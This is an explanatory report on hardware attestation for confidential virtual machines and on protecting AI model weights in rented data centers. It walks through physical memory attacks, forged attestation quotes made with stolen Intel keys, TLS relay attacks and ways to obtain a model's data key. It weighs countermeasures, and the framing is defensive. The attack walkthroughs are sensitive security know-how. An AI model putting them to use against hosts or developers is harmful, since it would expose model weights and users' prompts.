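Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a design by Rezabek and colleagues, ties a CVM to its host's TPM and also covers the host's software. Covering the software is useful because the owner of a machine with a valid POE could still run a modified hypervisor that spies on the CVM through software side channels.

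Cloud providers normally give each virtual machine a virtual TPM (vTPM), which is host software that behaves like the chip. DCEA can use the provider's own vTPM, but its stronger version is for a customer who rents a whole server and doesn't trust whoever manages the hypervisor:

1. The cloud provider certifies the identity key of the server's physical TPM.
2. When the server starts, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology records hashes of the hypervisor and the vTPM software in the physical TPM.
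3. The vTPM creates a signing key that works only while those hashes match approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half.
4. The CVM puts the same hash in its TDX quote.
5. The relying party checks both sets of signatures, the random number and the key hash. It also compares the CVM's software measurements in the quote with those from the vTPM.

An attacker who substitutes a vTPM signature from another server fails at step 5, because that server's vTPM has a different key. Modifying the other server's software to help with the relay would change the hashes from step 2 and lock its signing key.

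Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that DCEA stops relays, assuming nobody can forge hardware signatures. TEE.fail broke that assumption. An attacker with a stolen PCK could rent a virtual machine in the right cloud, then forge a TDX quote containing the hash of its vTPM key and matching measurements. The forged quote would still come with the Chip ID of the machine the PCK was stolen from, so a relying party should also check that ID against the provider's list.

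The team built its prototype on Google Cloud, the only one of the five providers it surveyed that fully supported both versions on TDX. The comparison in step 5 needs registers for software loaded after launch, which SEV-SNP lacks.

#### An organization's own certificates

*TEE Anchor*, a September 2026 proposal from the Japanese company Acompany, lets any organization vouch for its own machines. The organization reads each machine's Chip ID from evidence signed by the processor maker and puts it in an ordinary digital certificate signed with the organization's own key. The relying party does the normal attestation checks, then checks that the Chip ID in the certificate matches the one in the attestation evidence.

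Certifying an attestation key instead would require a new certificate after every security update. The design covers SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA, but the CCA tests used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

### What the checks cost

| Operation | Average time |
| --- | --- |
| TEE Anchor's extra check, TDX | 5.2 ms |
| TEE Anchor's extra check, SGX | 5.5 ms |
| Signed report from a vTPM | About 300 ms |
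| Signed report from a physical TPM | About 550 ms |
| Full DCEA process on Google Cloud | About 600 ms |

The first two figures cover only the relying party's work, not the time to produce the attestation report and send it over a network. The TPM figures, by contrast, measure the time to produce a signature. TEE Anchor is clearly faster, but a ratio of 60 or 100 to 1 overstates the difference a user would notice.

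None of these delays is a serious obstacle. A relying party usually runs the check once per connection, and 0.6 seconds is short compared with a CVM's startup time. The TPM signature and the TDX quote can also be produced in parallel.

### A stolen key from an unlisted machine

Suppose a hospital group runs its own TDX servers and uses TEE Anchor to certify them. One server has Chip ID 1001 (real IDs are much longer). A research partner wants to send patient data to that server. An attacker has bought a different server, with Chip ID 7777, and extracted its PCK.

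1. The partner sends a random number, which the attacker intercepts.
2. The attacker writes a false TDX quote with the expected launch measurement, the random number and a hash of the attacker's own encryption key.
3. The attacker signs the quote with a new attestation key and certifies that key with the stolen PCK. They attach Intel's certificate for the PCK, which contains Chip ID 7777, and the hospital's published certificate for server 1001.
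4. The partner follows the signatures from the quote up to Intel. They are all valid, and Intel hasn't revoked the PCK because nobody has reported the theft.
5. The partner checks the hospital's signature on its certificate, which is also valid.
6. The partner compares the Chip IDs. One is 7777 and the other is 1001, so the partner refuses to send the data.

The attacker can't easily make the numbers match. Changing 7777 to 1001 in Intel's certificate would invalidate Intel's signature. Intel's genuine certificate for server 1001 contains a different public key, so signatures made with the stolen PCK would not verify against it. Creating a hospital certificate for 7777 would require the hospital's signing key.

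### A listed machine that an insider has tampered with

Suppose a hospital technician puts an interposer in server 1001 and extracts its PCK. The technician can forge the same quote and attach Intel's certificate for server 1001. At step 6 both Chip IDs are 1001, so the partner sends the data.

The technician could also use DDRop and leave the keys alone. Server 1001 would then sign a report with a false launch measurement and its own real Chip ID, which is on the list.

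A Chip ID check limits the attack to people with physical access to a listed server. A relying party can narrow this further by accepting only the machine it expects to use. Otherwise, a key from any of a provider's thousands of listed servers would be enough for the attack.

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) warn in *Mind the Gap* that a dishonest data center operator could move an endorsed machine elsewhere, and it would keep passing the check until its endorsement expired or the provider updated its records. They describe all such proofs as snapshots that depend on the provider's inventory.

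POEs do help if someone stole a server's key before the organization bought the server. An SGX factory reset gives the server a new PIID. If the organization runs the reset before creating its POE, the PIID in the POE won't match the one in the stolen key's certificate.

#### Would an operator attack its own hardware?

All of these schemes assume that whoever controls the listed machines won't attack them or let anyone else do so. *TEE Anchor* excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's machines from its threat model and makes the organization responsible for its own security and purchasing.

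Rezabek and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a cloud provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain. The provider also usually has no stake in a dispute between its customer and that customer's users, so both can treat it as a neutral third party.

This argument is good when an ordinary customer uses a large public cloud, but it depends on the chance that the provider would be caught. If exposure would cost the provider $10 billion and the chance of exposure is 1%, the expected loss is $100 million. That is more than most customers' data is worth to an attacker, but a few targets could be worth more. Passive interposers and stolen keys are hard to detect, so the chance of exposure may well be low.

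The argument is also weaker for a small hosting company with little reputation to lose. It doesn't apply to a bribed employee or a government that orders the provider to cooperate, because neither would bear most of the harm to the provider.

### Privacy and revocation

A permanent machine identifier can reveal information that customers and providers would rather keep private. Bronk and colleagues warn that anyone who sees a PIID repeatedly can track that machine, and that a POE also reveals its owner. The certificates for a cloud vTPM often contain the region and availability zone.

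Rezabek and colleagues suggest doing the comparison inside the CVM and sending out only a yes or no. However, someone with a stolen PCK could forge a quote from a CVM that doesn't exist and answer "yes". The researchers also propose a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the machine belongs to one of several approved providers without showing which. This would require cloud providers to publish lists of their certificates or machines, and the researchers expect the main challenge to be persuading them to do so.

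An owner also needs a way to withdraw its endorsement when it sells a machine or discovers tampering. With TEE Anchor, the owner publishes its own revocation list, so it doesn't have to wait for Intel or AMD to act. Checking the list adds less than a millisecond.

The POE format has no way to revoke a single endorsement. Bronk and colleagues advise owners to limit how long each endorsement lasts and to renew them alongside Intel's security updates. But the default lifetime in Intel's tool is five years, so a machine could still be accepted for years after it has left the building. An owner can cancel an endorsement sooner by revoking the certificate that signed it, but this also cancels every other endorsement signed with that certificate. Using a separate signing certificate for each batch of machines limits how many endorsements are cancelled at once.

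### Diverted connections

A relying party may check the right machine but be connected to a different one. Most software secures its connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS), in which a server normally proves its identity with a certificate for its domain name. "Attested TLS" adds attestation to the connection, so that the client can verify that the connection ends inside a TEE.

Some designs replaced the ordinary certificate with attestation instead of using both. The client can then confirm that it has reached a genuine TEE with the right code, but not that the TEE belongs to the company it meant to contact. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found this problem in Intel's RA-TLS and in a draft internet standard. In the resulting diversion attack, an attacker who has the attestation key of any one machine in the world redirects the client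 to that machine (Sardar 2026, *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*). A Chip ID check would stop this if the machine wasn't on the list of approved chips.

#### Relays between two connections

A Chip ID check by itself doesn't detect a relay between two TLS connections. Suppose an attacker has obtained the private key that a CVM on server 1001 uses for TLS. The attacker accepts a connection from the client and opens another to the CVM. The CVM sends its attestation evidence to the attacker, who passes it on to the client. The evidence is genuine and the Chip ID is correct, but the attacker can decrypt the data the client sends.

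Attested TLS designs try to prevent this by including something from the connection in the evidence, such as the client's random number or the server's public key. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated proof tool to analyze seven ways of doing this during the handshake, the exchange of messages that sets up a connection, and finds all seven insecure. The attacker can forward the random number to the CVM and use the stolen key to pose as the owner of the public key, so the same evidence fits both connections.

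The researchers recommend attesting after the handshake, when the two ends of each connection share a secret unique to that connection. If the client and the attacker share secret *S*₁, and the attacker and the CVM share *S*₂, the CVM's evidence contains a value derived from *S*₂. The client expects one derived from *S*₁ and rejects the evidence. In April 2026 Sardar knew of no attacks on this approach, but a formal proof of its security was still in progress.

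*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes another design, in which the confidential VM attests the key material it contributes to the current connection. The client still checks the server's ordinary identity separately.

*TEE Anchor* argues that its check also helps against relays, because stealing the CVM's private key would require a physical attack, which a trustworthy organization would prevent. That argument leaves out software bugs. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues add that a key may be guessable if the CVM generated it with poor random numbers. They cite a flaw that made AMD's Zen 5 processors sometimes return insufficiently random values while reporting success, but they don't claim the flaw broke any attested TLS product.

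#### Which products were affected

The relay flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products. On September 4, Privasys, another affected developer, switched to performing attestation after the handshake. Later that month, Sardar and colleagues still considered the Contrast and Meta implementations vulnerable.

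The attested TLS flaw affects one way of tying attestation to a connection, despite headlines that the core trust mechanism of confidential computing was broken. Anjuna objected to those headlines in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*. It sells confidential computing software, so it has a commercial interest in saying this, but it is right about the scope. Developers can fix this flaw by changing their software, but they can't fix a processor's memory encryption that way.

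The software fix doesn't stop someone with a stolen PCK, who can put a value derived from *S*₁ directly into a forged report. A relying party needs both the Chip ID check to reject keys from unlisted machines and the connection secret to detect relays from listed ones.

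## Running AI models in data centers the developer does not control

Chip ID checks stop outsiders from substituting their own machines, but they don't protect against tampering with the approved machines. An AI developer who rents servers therefore risks losing its model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Weights can cost many millions of dollars to produce, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The risk depends largely on who can open the server, how long they have alone with it, and whether they also control its software.

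### Who can reach the memory slots

In their usual form, all five attacks require physical access to the server and control of software on it. They differ in how long the attacker's hardware must stay installed.

| Attack | Work at the server | How long the hardware stays | Software control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadRAM | Rewrite one module's SPD chip | No added hardware | Hypervisor |
| Battering RAM | Fit an interposer | Until the attack is over | Hypervisor or operating system |
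| WireTap | Fit an interposer and logic analyzer | About 45 minutes for an attestation key | Operating system |
| TEE.fail | Fit an interposer and logic analyzer | Reportedly three minutes for a key | Operating system |
| DDRop | Fit an interposer | Until the attack is over | Hypervisor and BIOS |

The software requirement is less of an obstacle for an attacker who only wants an attestation key. Reading a customer's running CVM requires control of the hypervisor underneath it. But Intel's attestation enclaves also run on a server with no customers, so an attacker with sole access to the machine could use their own operating system to extract the PCK, then restore the server to its original state.

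The next table compares the resources different people have, including time and privacy. The entries for those two are estimates because operators rarely publish how long technicians spend alone with servers. Colocation staff work in buildings where companies rent space, power and cooling for their own servers.

| Who | Time with the server | Privacy | Control of host software | Attacks within reach |
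| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Unlimited | Complete | Full | All five |
| Technicians and contractors | Minutes to hours per repair | Partial, with cameras and logs | Usually none while customers are using it | Key theft during a repair, others with an accomplice |
| Colocation staff | Minutes to hours, if they can open the rack | Partial | None | Key theft, others with an accomplice |
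| Repair and recycling firms | Days, or permanently | Complete | Full, but with no customer data | Key theft |
| Factories, shippers and resellers | Hours to weeks before delivery | Complete | Full before delivery, usually none after | Key theft, planting hardware for later use |
| States | As long as the operator must cooperate | Often protected by secrecy orders | Through the operator | All five |

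Technicians often have reason to open AI servers. In 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Staff can clear some faults remotely, but failures are so frequent that shutting down a server for repair looks routine.

People have also bribed employees to install hardware. Muhammad Fahd, who ran a scheme to unlock AT&T phones, paid workers at a call center in Washington State to install malware and unauthorized devices on AT&T's network. A US court sentenced Fahd to 12 years in prison in 2021.

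Equipment can leave its owner's control when it is retired. Morgan Stanley hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to dispose of thousands of hard drives and servers, and some appeared on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. The bank agreed to pay a $35 million penalty in 2022. A discarded confidential-computing server has nothing readable in its memory modules, but its processor still holds the secrets from which its PCK is derived.

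In the best-documented supply-chain case, the US National Security Agency intercepted shipments of servers and routers, installed surveillance implants and sent the packages on, according to an internal agency document from 2010 that journalists published in 2014. Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 report of spy chips on Supermicro server boards is much weaker evidence, because the companies it named denied it and nobody has publicly produced such a board. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, lists hardware tampering before installation among the neglected threats to AI data centers and includes cables, cooling and power systems as possible targets.

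States can also gain access through the data center's operator. In 2024 the US Congress extended Section 702, a foreign surveillance law, to service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, a definition broad enough to include data center companies. In 2023 the administrators of jabber.ru, a messaging service hosted in Germany, found that someone was intercepting users' encrypted connections from inside the hosting companies' networks. They suspected a police order, but no authority confirmed one.

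These cases show that people get the access needed to install a memory interposer, but none of them involved one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US policy research organization RAND, drew on interviews with 31 experts. They generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but their views on physical and supply-chain attacks varied widely. Several national security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of public cases would understate the danger.

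### Sending a model to a rented server

Suppose a developer rents a GPU server with Intel TDX to run a model with 200 billion 16-bit weights, which take up 400 GB. The developer follows the reference design in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs, an AI security company now called Irregular.

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, uploads the encrypted file to the host's storage and keeps the data key on a key server.
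2. The host starts a CVM with a loader program that contains no secrets.
3. The CVM generates a new key pair and requests an attestation report that includes the public key.
4. The key server checks the report, encrypts the data key with that public key and sends it to the CVM.
5. The CVM decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU.
6. Users check the CVM's attestation, then send prompts that only the CVM can decrypt.

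The table shows what a physical attacker who also controls the host could get at each point.

| Point | Attack | What the attacker gets | What the attacker still lacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upload | Copying the file, with no physical attack | Encrypted weights | Data key |
| Key release | Forged attestation report | Data key, and with it the weights | Users' prompts |
| Key arrival | Recording the memory bus | Possibly the data key | Users' prompts |
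| Loading | DDRop's debug attack | Data key and any weights in CVM memory | Direct access to GPU memory |
| Use | DDRop's debug attack | Prompts and answers then in CVM memory | Earlier and later conversations, unless the attacker repeats the attack |
| Use | Forged report shown to users | Prompts from users the attacker can divert | A way to answer, without the model or a link to the real service |

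#### The key release

Step 4 is the most dangerous because sending the data key to the wrong CVM even once exposes the whole model. With DDRop, the operator can start a backdoored CVM on the rented server and give it the expected launch measurement. The key server receives a valid report from the right machine and sends the data key. The operator, who already has the encrypted file, can then decrypt it on another computer.

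An outsider with a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from another server can also forge the attestation report, but a Chip ID check stops that. The outsider would also need a copy of the encrypted file, which might come from a badly secured storage account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can keep an encrypted model for years and wait for a way to decrypt it. A stolen data key would be enough to decrypt the model.

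#### The running CVM

If the key server sends the data key to an honest CVM, passive listening is harder. The best target is probably the private key from step 3, which the CVM uses to decrypt the data key. Public-key code often processes a private key a few bits at a time, and TEE.fail exploited this to recover a Secret Network node's ECDH key. With the CVM's private key, a listener could decrypt the data key from recorded network traffic, although if the connection used TLS, they would have to recover another secret too.

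This is an extrapolation from their results. It would be harder on TDX than on SGX because each confidential virtual machine has its own memory encryption key, so the listener can't build the dictionary in a separate enclave.

An operator can instead use DDRop's debug attack if TDX is in its default integrity mode. The key server can refuse CVMs that start in debug mode, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise, but that check won't catch an attacker who turns debug mode on later. A careful loader would erase the data key as soon as it had decrypted the weights, but DDRop could in principle discard the write that erases it.

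#### Users' prompts

Whether reading prompts requires a physical attack depends on where they are decrypted. In one design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the service provider decrypts prompts before passing them to the CVM, so it can read them without a physical attack. In the end-to-end design, only the CVM can decrypt prompts, so an operator has to use the debug attack or a backdoored CVM to read them.

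An attacker who diverts users to a fake server must also give them plausible answers, either by running stolen weights or by forwarding their prompts to the real service and returning its replies.

#### Where the key server should be

The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient place to keep the data key, but the provider then has physical and network access to the system that holds it and could get the key without an interposer. Someone who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account could do the same by changing the rules for releasing the key.

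A key server on the developer's premises avoids both problems. The developer then has to build and secure it, check attestation reports correctly, and protect the server's connection to the rented machines.

The third option is to run the key server inside a TEE next to the model, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's report as effectively requiring this for the most sensitive models. They add that some CVMs have no suitable permanent storage, so the key server would have to stay running and keep the key in encrypted RAM. An operator with DDRop could then take as long as they liked to read the key.

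RAND's recommendation assumes that the TEE also protects against physical attacks, and current Intel and AMD servers don't meet that condition. Until they do, a key server on the developer's own premises is the better choice against a hostile host. The key server doesn't protect the data key after releasing it, but an attacker who reads one CVM's memory gets only the keys sent to that CVM.

### Three kinds of host

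The same six steps carry very different risks depending on who runs the server.

A **large cloud provider** usually separates the people who repair machines from those who control the hypervisor, so a dishonest technician would need an accomplice to attack a running CVM. Amazon says its Nitro System gives its operators no access to customers' data, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the outside security firm NCC Group reviewed the design. Major providers also run facilities for classified US government work, so they have experience guarding against insiders, though their ordinary data centers may not have the same controls.

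Those controls don't restrain the provider as a company, or a state that can compel it. Here the developer relies mainly on the provider's concern for its reputation, as Rezabek and colleagues do in their proof-of-location design. They also assume that nobody tampered with the server before it arrived at the data center and that the provider clears sensitive keys when a machine leaves. A developer can ask the provider how it ensures both.

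With a **smaller GPU provider in shared premises**, more companies have physical access to the server. The provider owns the machines, a colocation company runs the building, and a hardware supplier may send engineers to replace parts. In a small company, the same employee may change memory modules and administer the hypervisor, which could give one person all the access the attack needs.

Remote management adds another route. Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and reconfigure the machine remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, warns that a compromise of these controllers can spread across a whole cluster. A technician in the building who broke into the network connecting them could gain much of the control over software that their job doesn't give them.

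A developer can reduce these risks by renting whole servers in a locked cage, keeping the management network separate, and requiring two people for any work on the machines. Unless the contract requires these measures, a small host is a poor choice for weights that a competitor or a foreign government would pay to steal.

An anonymous operator controls the server and the hypervisor, can work unobserved, and can run any attack that works on its hardware. A list of approved chips doesn't help if the operator's own chip is on it. A deposit that the operator loses for cheating helps only if someone detects the cheating and the deposit is worth more than the data.

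Anonymous hosts are still useful for running models whose weights are already public, but the operator may be able to read users' prompts.

### What AI developers and their advisers recommend

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels for model weights, based on the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Physical security it adds |
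| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | A cloud provider's data center |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Guards, authorized staff only, restricted and logged visits |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Guards or locks at all times, regular sweeps for intruders and unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | More guards, detailed access logs, no devices near the weights |
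| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, rigorous device inspections |

RAND adds confidential computing at SL4. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a strategic next step, but RAND considered the technology promising rather than ready for production use. Attacks published since then are a particular problem for this plan because an insider with hypervisor access and a $159 interposer can now defeat this SL4 measure. RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop.

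RAND recommends TEEs that resist physical attacks, so a developer who rents an ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP server and calls it SL4 has left out part of the requirement.

#### Anthropic and Pattern Labs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic published their paper in June 2025, three months before Battering RAM and WireTap. The paper classes physical attacks, tampering before delivery and theft of attestation keys as "systemic" risks, those that come with the underlying technology. Its example of a physical attack is cold boot, which memory encryption was designed to stop. Its general advice for systemic risks is to follow public disclosures and install patches promptly, which does little against interposers.

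The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, says the aim of confidential computing is to make access by a platform's owner "not an economically or logically viable attack". The equipment for these attacks costs between $50 and $1,000, so stealing model weights worth millions of dollars is economically viable unless the risk of getting caught is high.

Anthropic announced that it was researching and building confidential inference, and named the security of model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt it. Other developers already market this kind of protection to customers. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service designed to protect prompts and responses "even from the operator of the underlying infrastructure". If such a service runs on today's Intel or AMD servers, that protection is much weaker against an operator willing to open the machine.

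#### The 2026 drafts for SL5

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security staff from AI companies, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of the group's standard. It is designed to counter attacks comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with budgets of up to $1 billion.

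The draft secures the building itself rather than relying on a TEE to make up for an untrusted one. It puts weights in "Weight Enclaves", networks that each stay within a single facility and have no connection to outside networks. Nobody may enter the secure area alone, and anyone without the highest internal clearance, including a vendor's engineer, needs a constant escort. Inspectors examine critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterward, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

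Thiergart and colleagues also want the AI chip to protect itself without help from the CPU. They note that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depend on a CPU TEE for memory isolation and code verification. In their preferred design, the weights arrive encrypted, the CPU passes them to the AI chip, and only that chip can decrypt them.

Decrypting the weights only inside the AI chip's package would protect them from all five memory attacks, because neither the key nor the decrypted weights would enter a DIMM. A 2024 research prototype called Ascend-CC takes this approach. An attacker would have to break into the package, so the draft also calls for tamper protection around the chip's processing cores and memory. Buyers need to request such features years ahead, before the manufacturer finishes designing the chip.

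*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, states that existing TEEs "were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries". It proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, run the model and offer only a few functions to the outside. RAND suggested similar hardware in 2024.

RAND is now more optimistic about securing buildings than it was in 2024. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities for running trained models and concludes that proven technologies are enough to build them today. Because these facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for AI services in general.

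#### Apple's inspected servers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests that are too large for a phone, addresses physical tampering more directly than most commercial services do. Apple says in *Private Cloud Compute* that even an attacker who tampers with servers in the supply chain should not be able to target a particular user without attempting to compromise the whole system.

Apple takes high-resolution images of a server's components before sealing it for shipment and activating a tamper switch. Staff check the server again at the data center, and an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for that server's hardware keys, and users' devices will not send data to a server without this certificate. Apple's chips also have their memory in the processor package, which leaves no DIMM slot for an interposer.

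These checks help against tampering in transit, but users can't verify for themselves that Apple inspected a particular machine properly, so they still depend on Apple and its observer. Apple (2026) published a SOC 3 report, a public summary of an audit, on its system for preparing these servers for use. The report covers May 2025 to April 2026 and includes management's statement that its controls worked.

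The system may also be moving beyond Apple's hardware. In June 2026 a developer posted *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors* on Apple's forum, citing reports that the system now also ran on NVIDIA hardware in Google's data centers and asking whether Apple's original guarantees still held there. The post is not confirmation from Apple. The question matters because a server with removable memory in another company's building would need different physical protection from one that Apple designed and inspected itself.

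### Which precautions are worth taking

#### Accept only listed machines

A developer should release keys only to the Chip IDs of the servers it has rented. If it rents 40 of a provider's 10,000 servers, this restriction cuts the number of useful targets for an attacker from 10,000 to 40.

A developer should also remove servers from the list when the host sells or retires them, or when they go out for repair. A repaired server should return to the list only after it has been inspected and its attestation keys have been reset. The developer should remove old versions of the loader program too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could otherwise start an outdated, vulnerable version and use it to obtain the data key.

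#### Use separate keys for each machine

If every server receives the same data key, a key stolen from any of them decrypts every encrypted copy of the model. If each server has its own key, a thief also needs the specific copy that the stolen key decrypts. Separate keys can help investigators find the source of a leak, and they let the developer cut off one server without replacing the files on the others.

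For a model that fits on one server, there is no further benefit, because every copy contains the same weights. An attacker with one stolen key and its matching file can steal the whole model.

Separate keys protect much more if the developer splits a large model across several servers. If eight servers each have their own key and an equal part of the model file, an attacker who reads one server's memory gets an eighth of the weights and would have to compromise all eight servers to get the complete model. This works only if the key server ties each key to a specific Chip ID, because otherwise one forged machine could request all the keys.

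#### Keep keys for a short time

Short-lived keys work well for encrypting prompts. If the CVM uses a new key for each conversation and deletes the key afterward, someone who steals today's key can't read last week's recorded traffic.

Expiry dates do much less to protect model weights. An expiry date can stop the key server from issuing a data key, but it can't stop a thief who already has the key from decrypting an old copy of the file. Copying the 400 GB file over a 10-gigabit connection takes just over five minutes. Even if the developer re-encrypts the weights with a new key every night, the thief can still use the old key to decrypt a copy made before the change.

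It is more useful to limit when the key server is available. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping it disconnected, or "cold", for especially risky models and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. They also recommend logging every request. A developer who started one server but sees two requests in the log should investigate. But if the operator replaces the genuine CVM with a backdoored one at the scheduled time, the log will show only the one request the developer expected.

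#### Ask for inspection rights

The best time to inspect a server's memory slots is before the developer releases the first key. The inspector can also record the Chip ID, have the operator reset the attestation keys, and seal the case.

Occasional return visits are less effective. If an inspector comes on one random day in every 90, an interposer installed for a single day has about a 1% chance of being there during the visit. An attacker who needs only minutes to steal a key is even less likely to be caught. Inspections therefore need to be combined with seals, cameras and access logs that cover the time between visits.

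*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, proposes tamper-evident cameras and access controls that third parties could check. Customers could then verify some of the physical protection without relying entirely on the operator's word. This is still a proposal, and a large cloud provider may refuse to give individual customers that much access to a building that serves thousands of them. Developers with large contracts are better able to negotiate for this access.

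#### Keep the most valuable weights at home

Running models at its own site removes a developer's exposure to a hostile data center operator, but not to its own employees, its suppliers or the state. RAND notes that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operations against organizations within their borders. Moving the servers also helps little if the new site is less secure than the cloud provider's.

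The main advantage is that one organization can control the building, the host software and the network. Thiergart and colleagues use this control to limit how fast any data can leave a Weight Enclave, so a thief who got past the TEE would have the weights but could not send them out quickly. At 1 megabit per second, sending out the 400 GB model would take 37 days, while the connection could still carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text per second, at about four bytes each.

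That limit protects the weights only if the encrypted file also stays inside. A thief who already had the file outside would need only the 256-bit data key, which would cross the same connection in about a quarter of a millisecond. In the rented-server scenario, the host has the file from the first step.

A developer therefore has good reason to run its most capable unreleased models, and keep every copy of them, including encrypted backups, in its own facility or a dedicated one with comparable control. A large cloud provider is a reasonable choice for models whose theft would be costly but not dangerous, as long as the developer runs its own key server and accepts only the machines it has rented.
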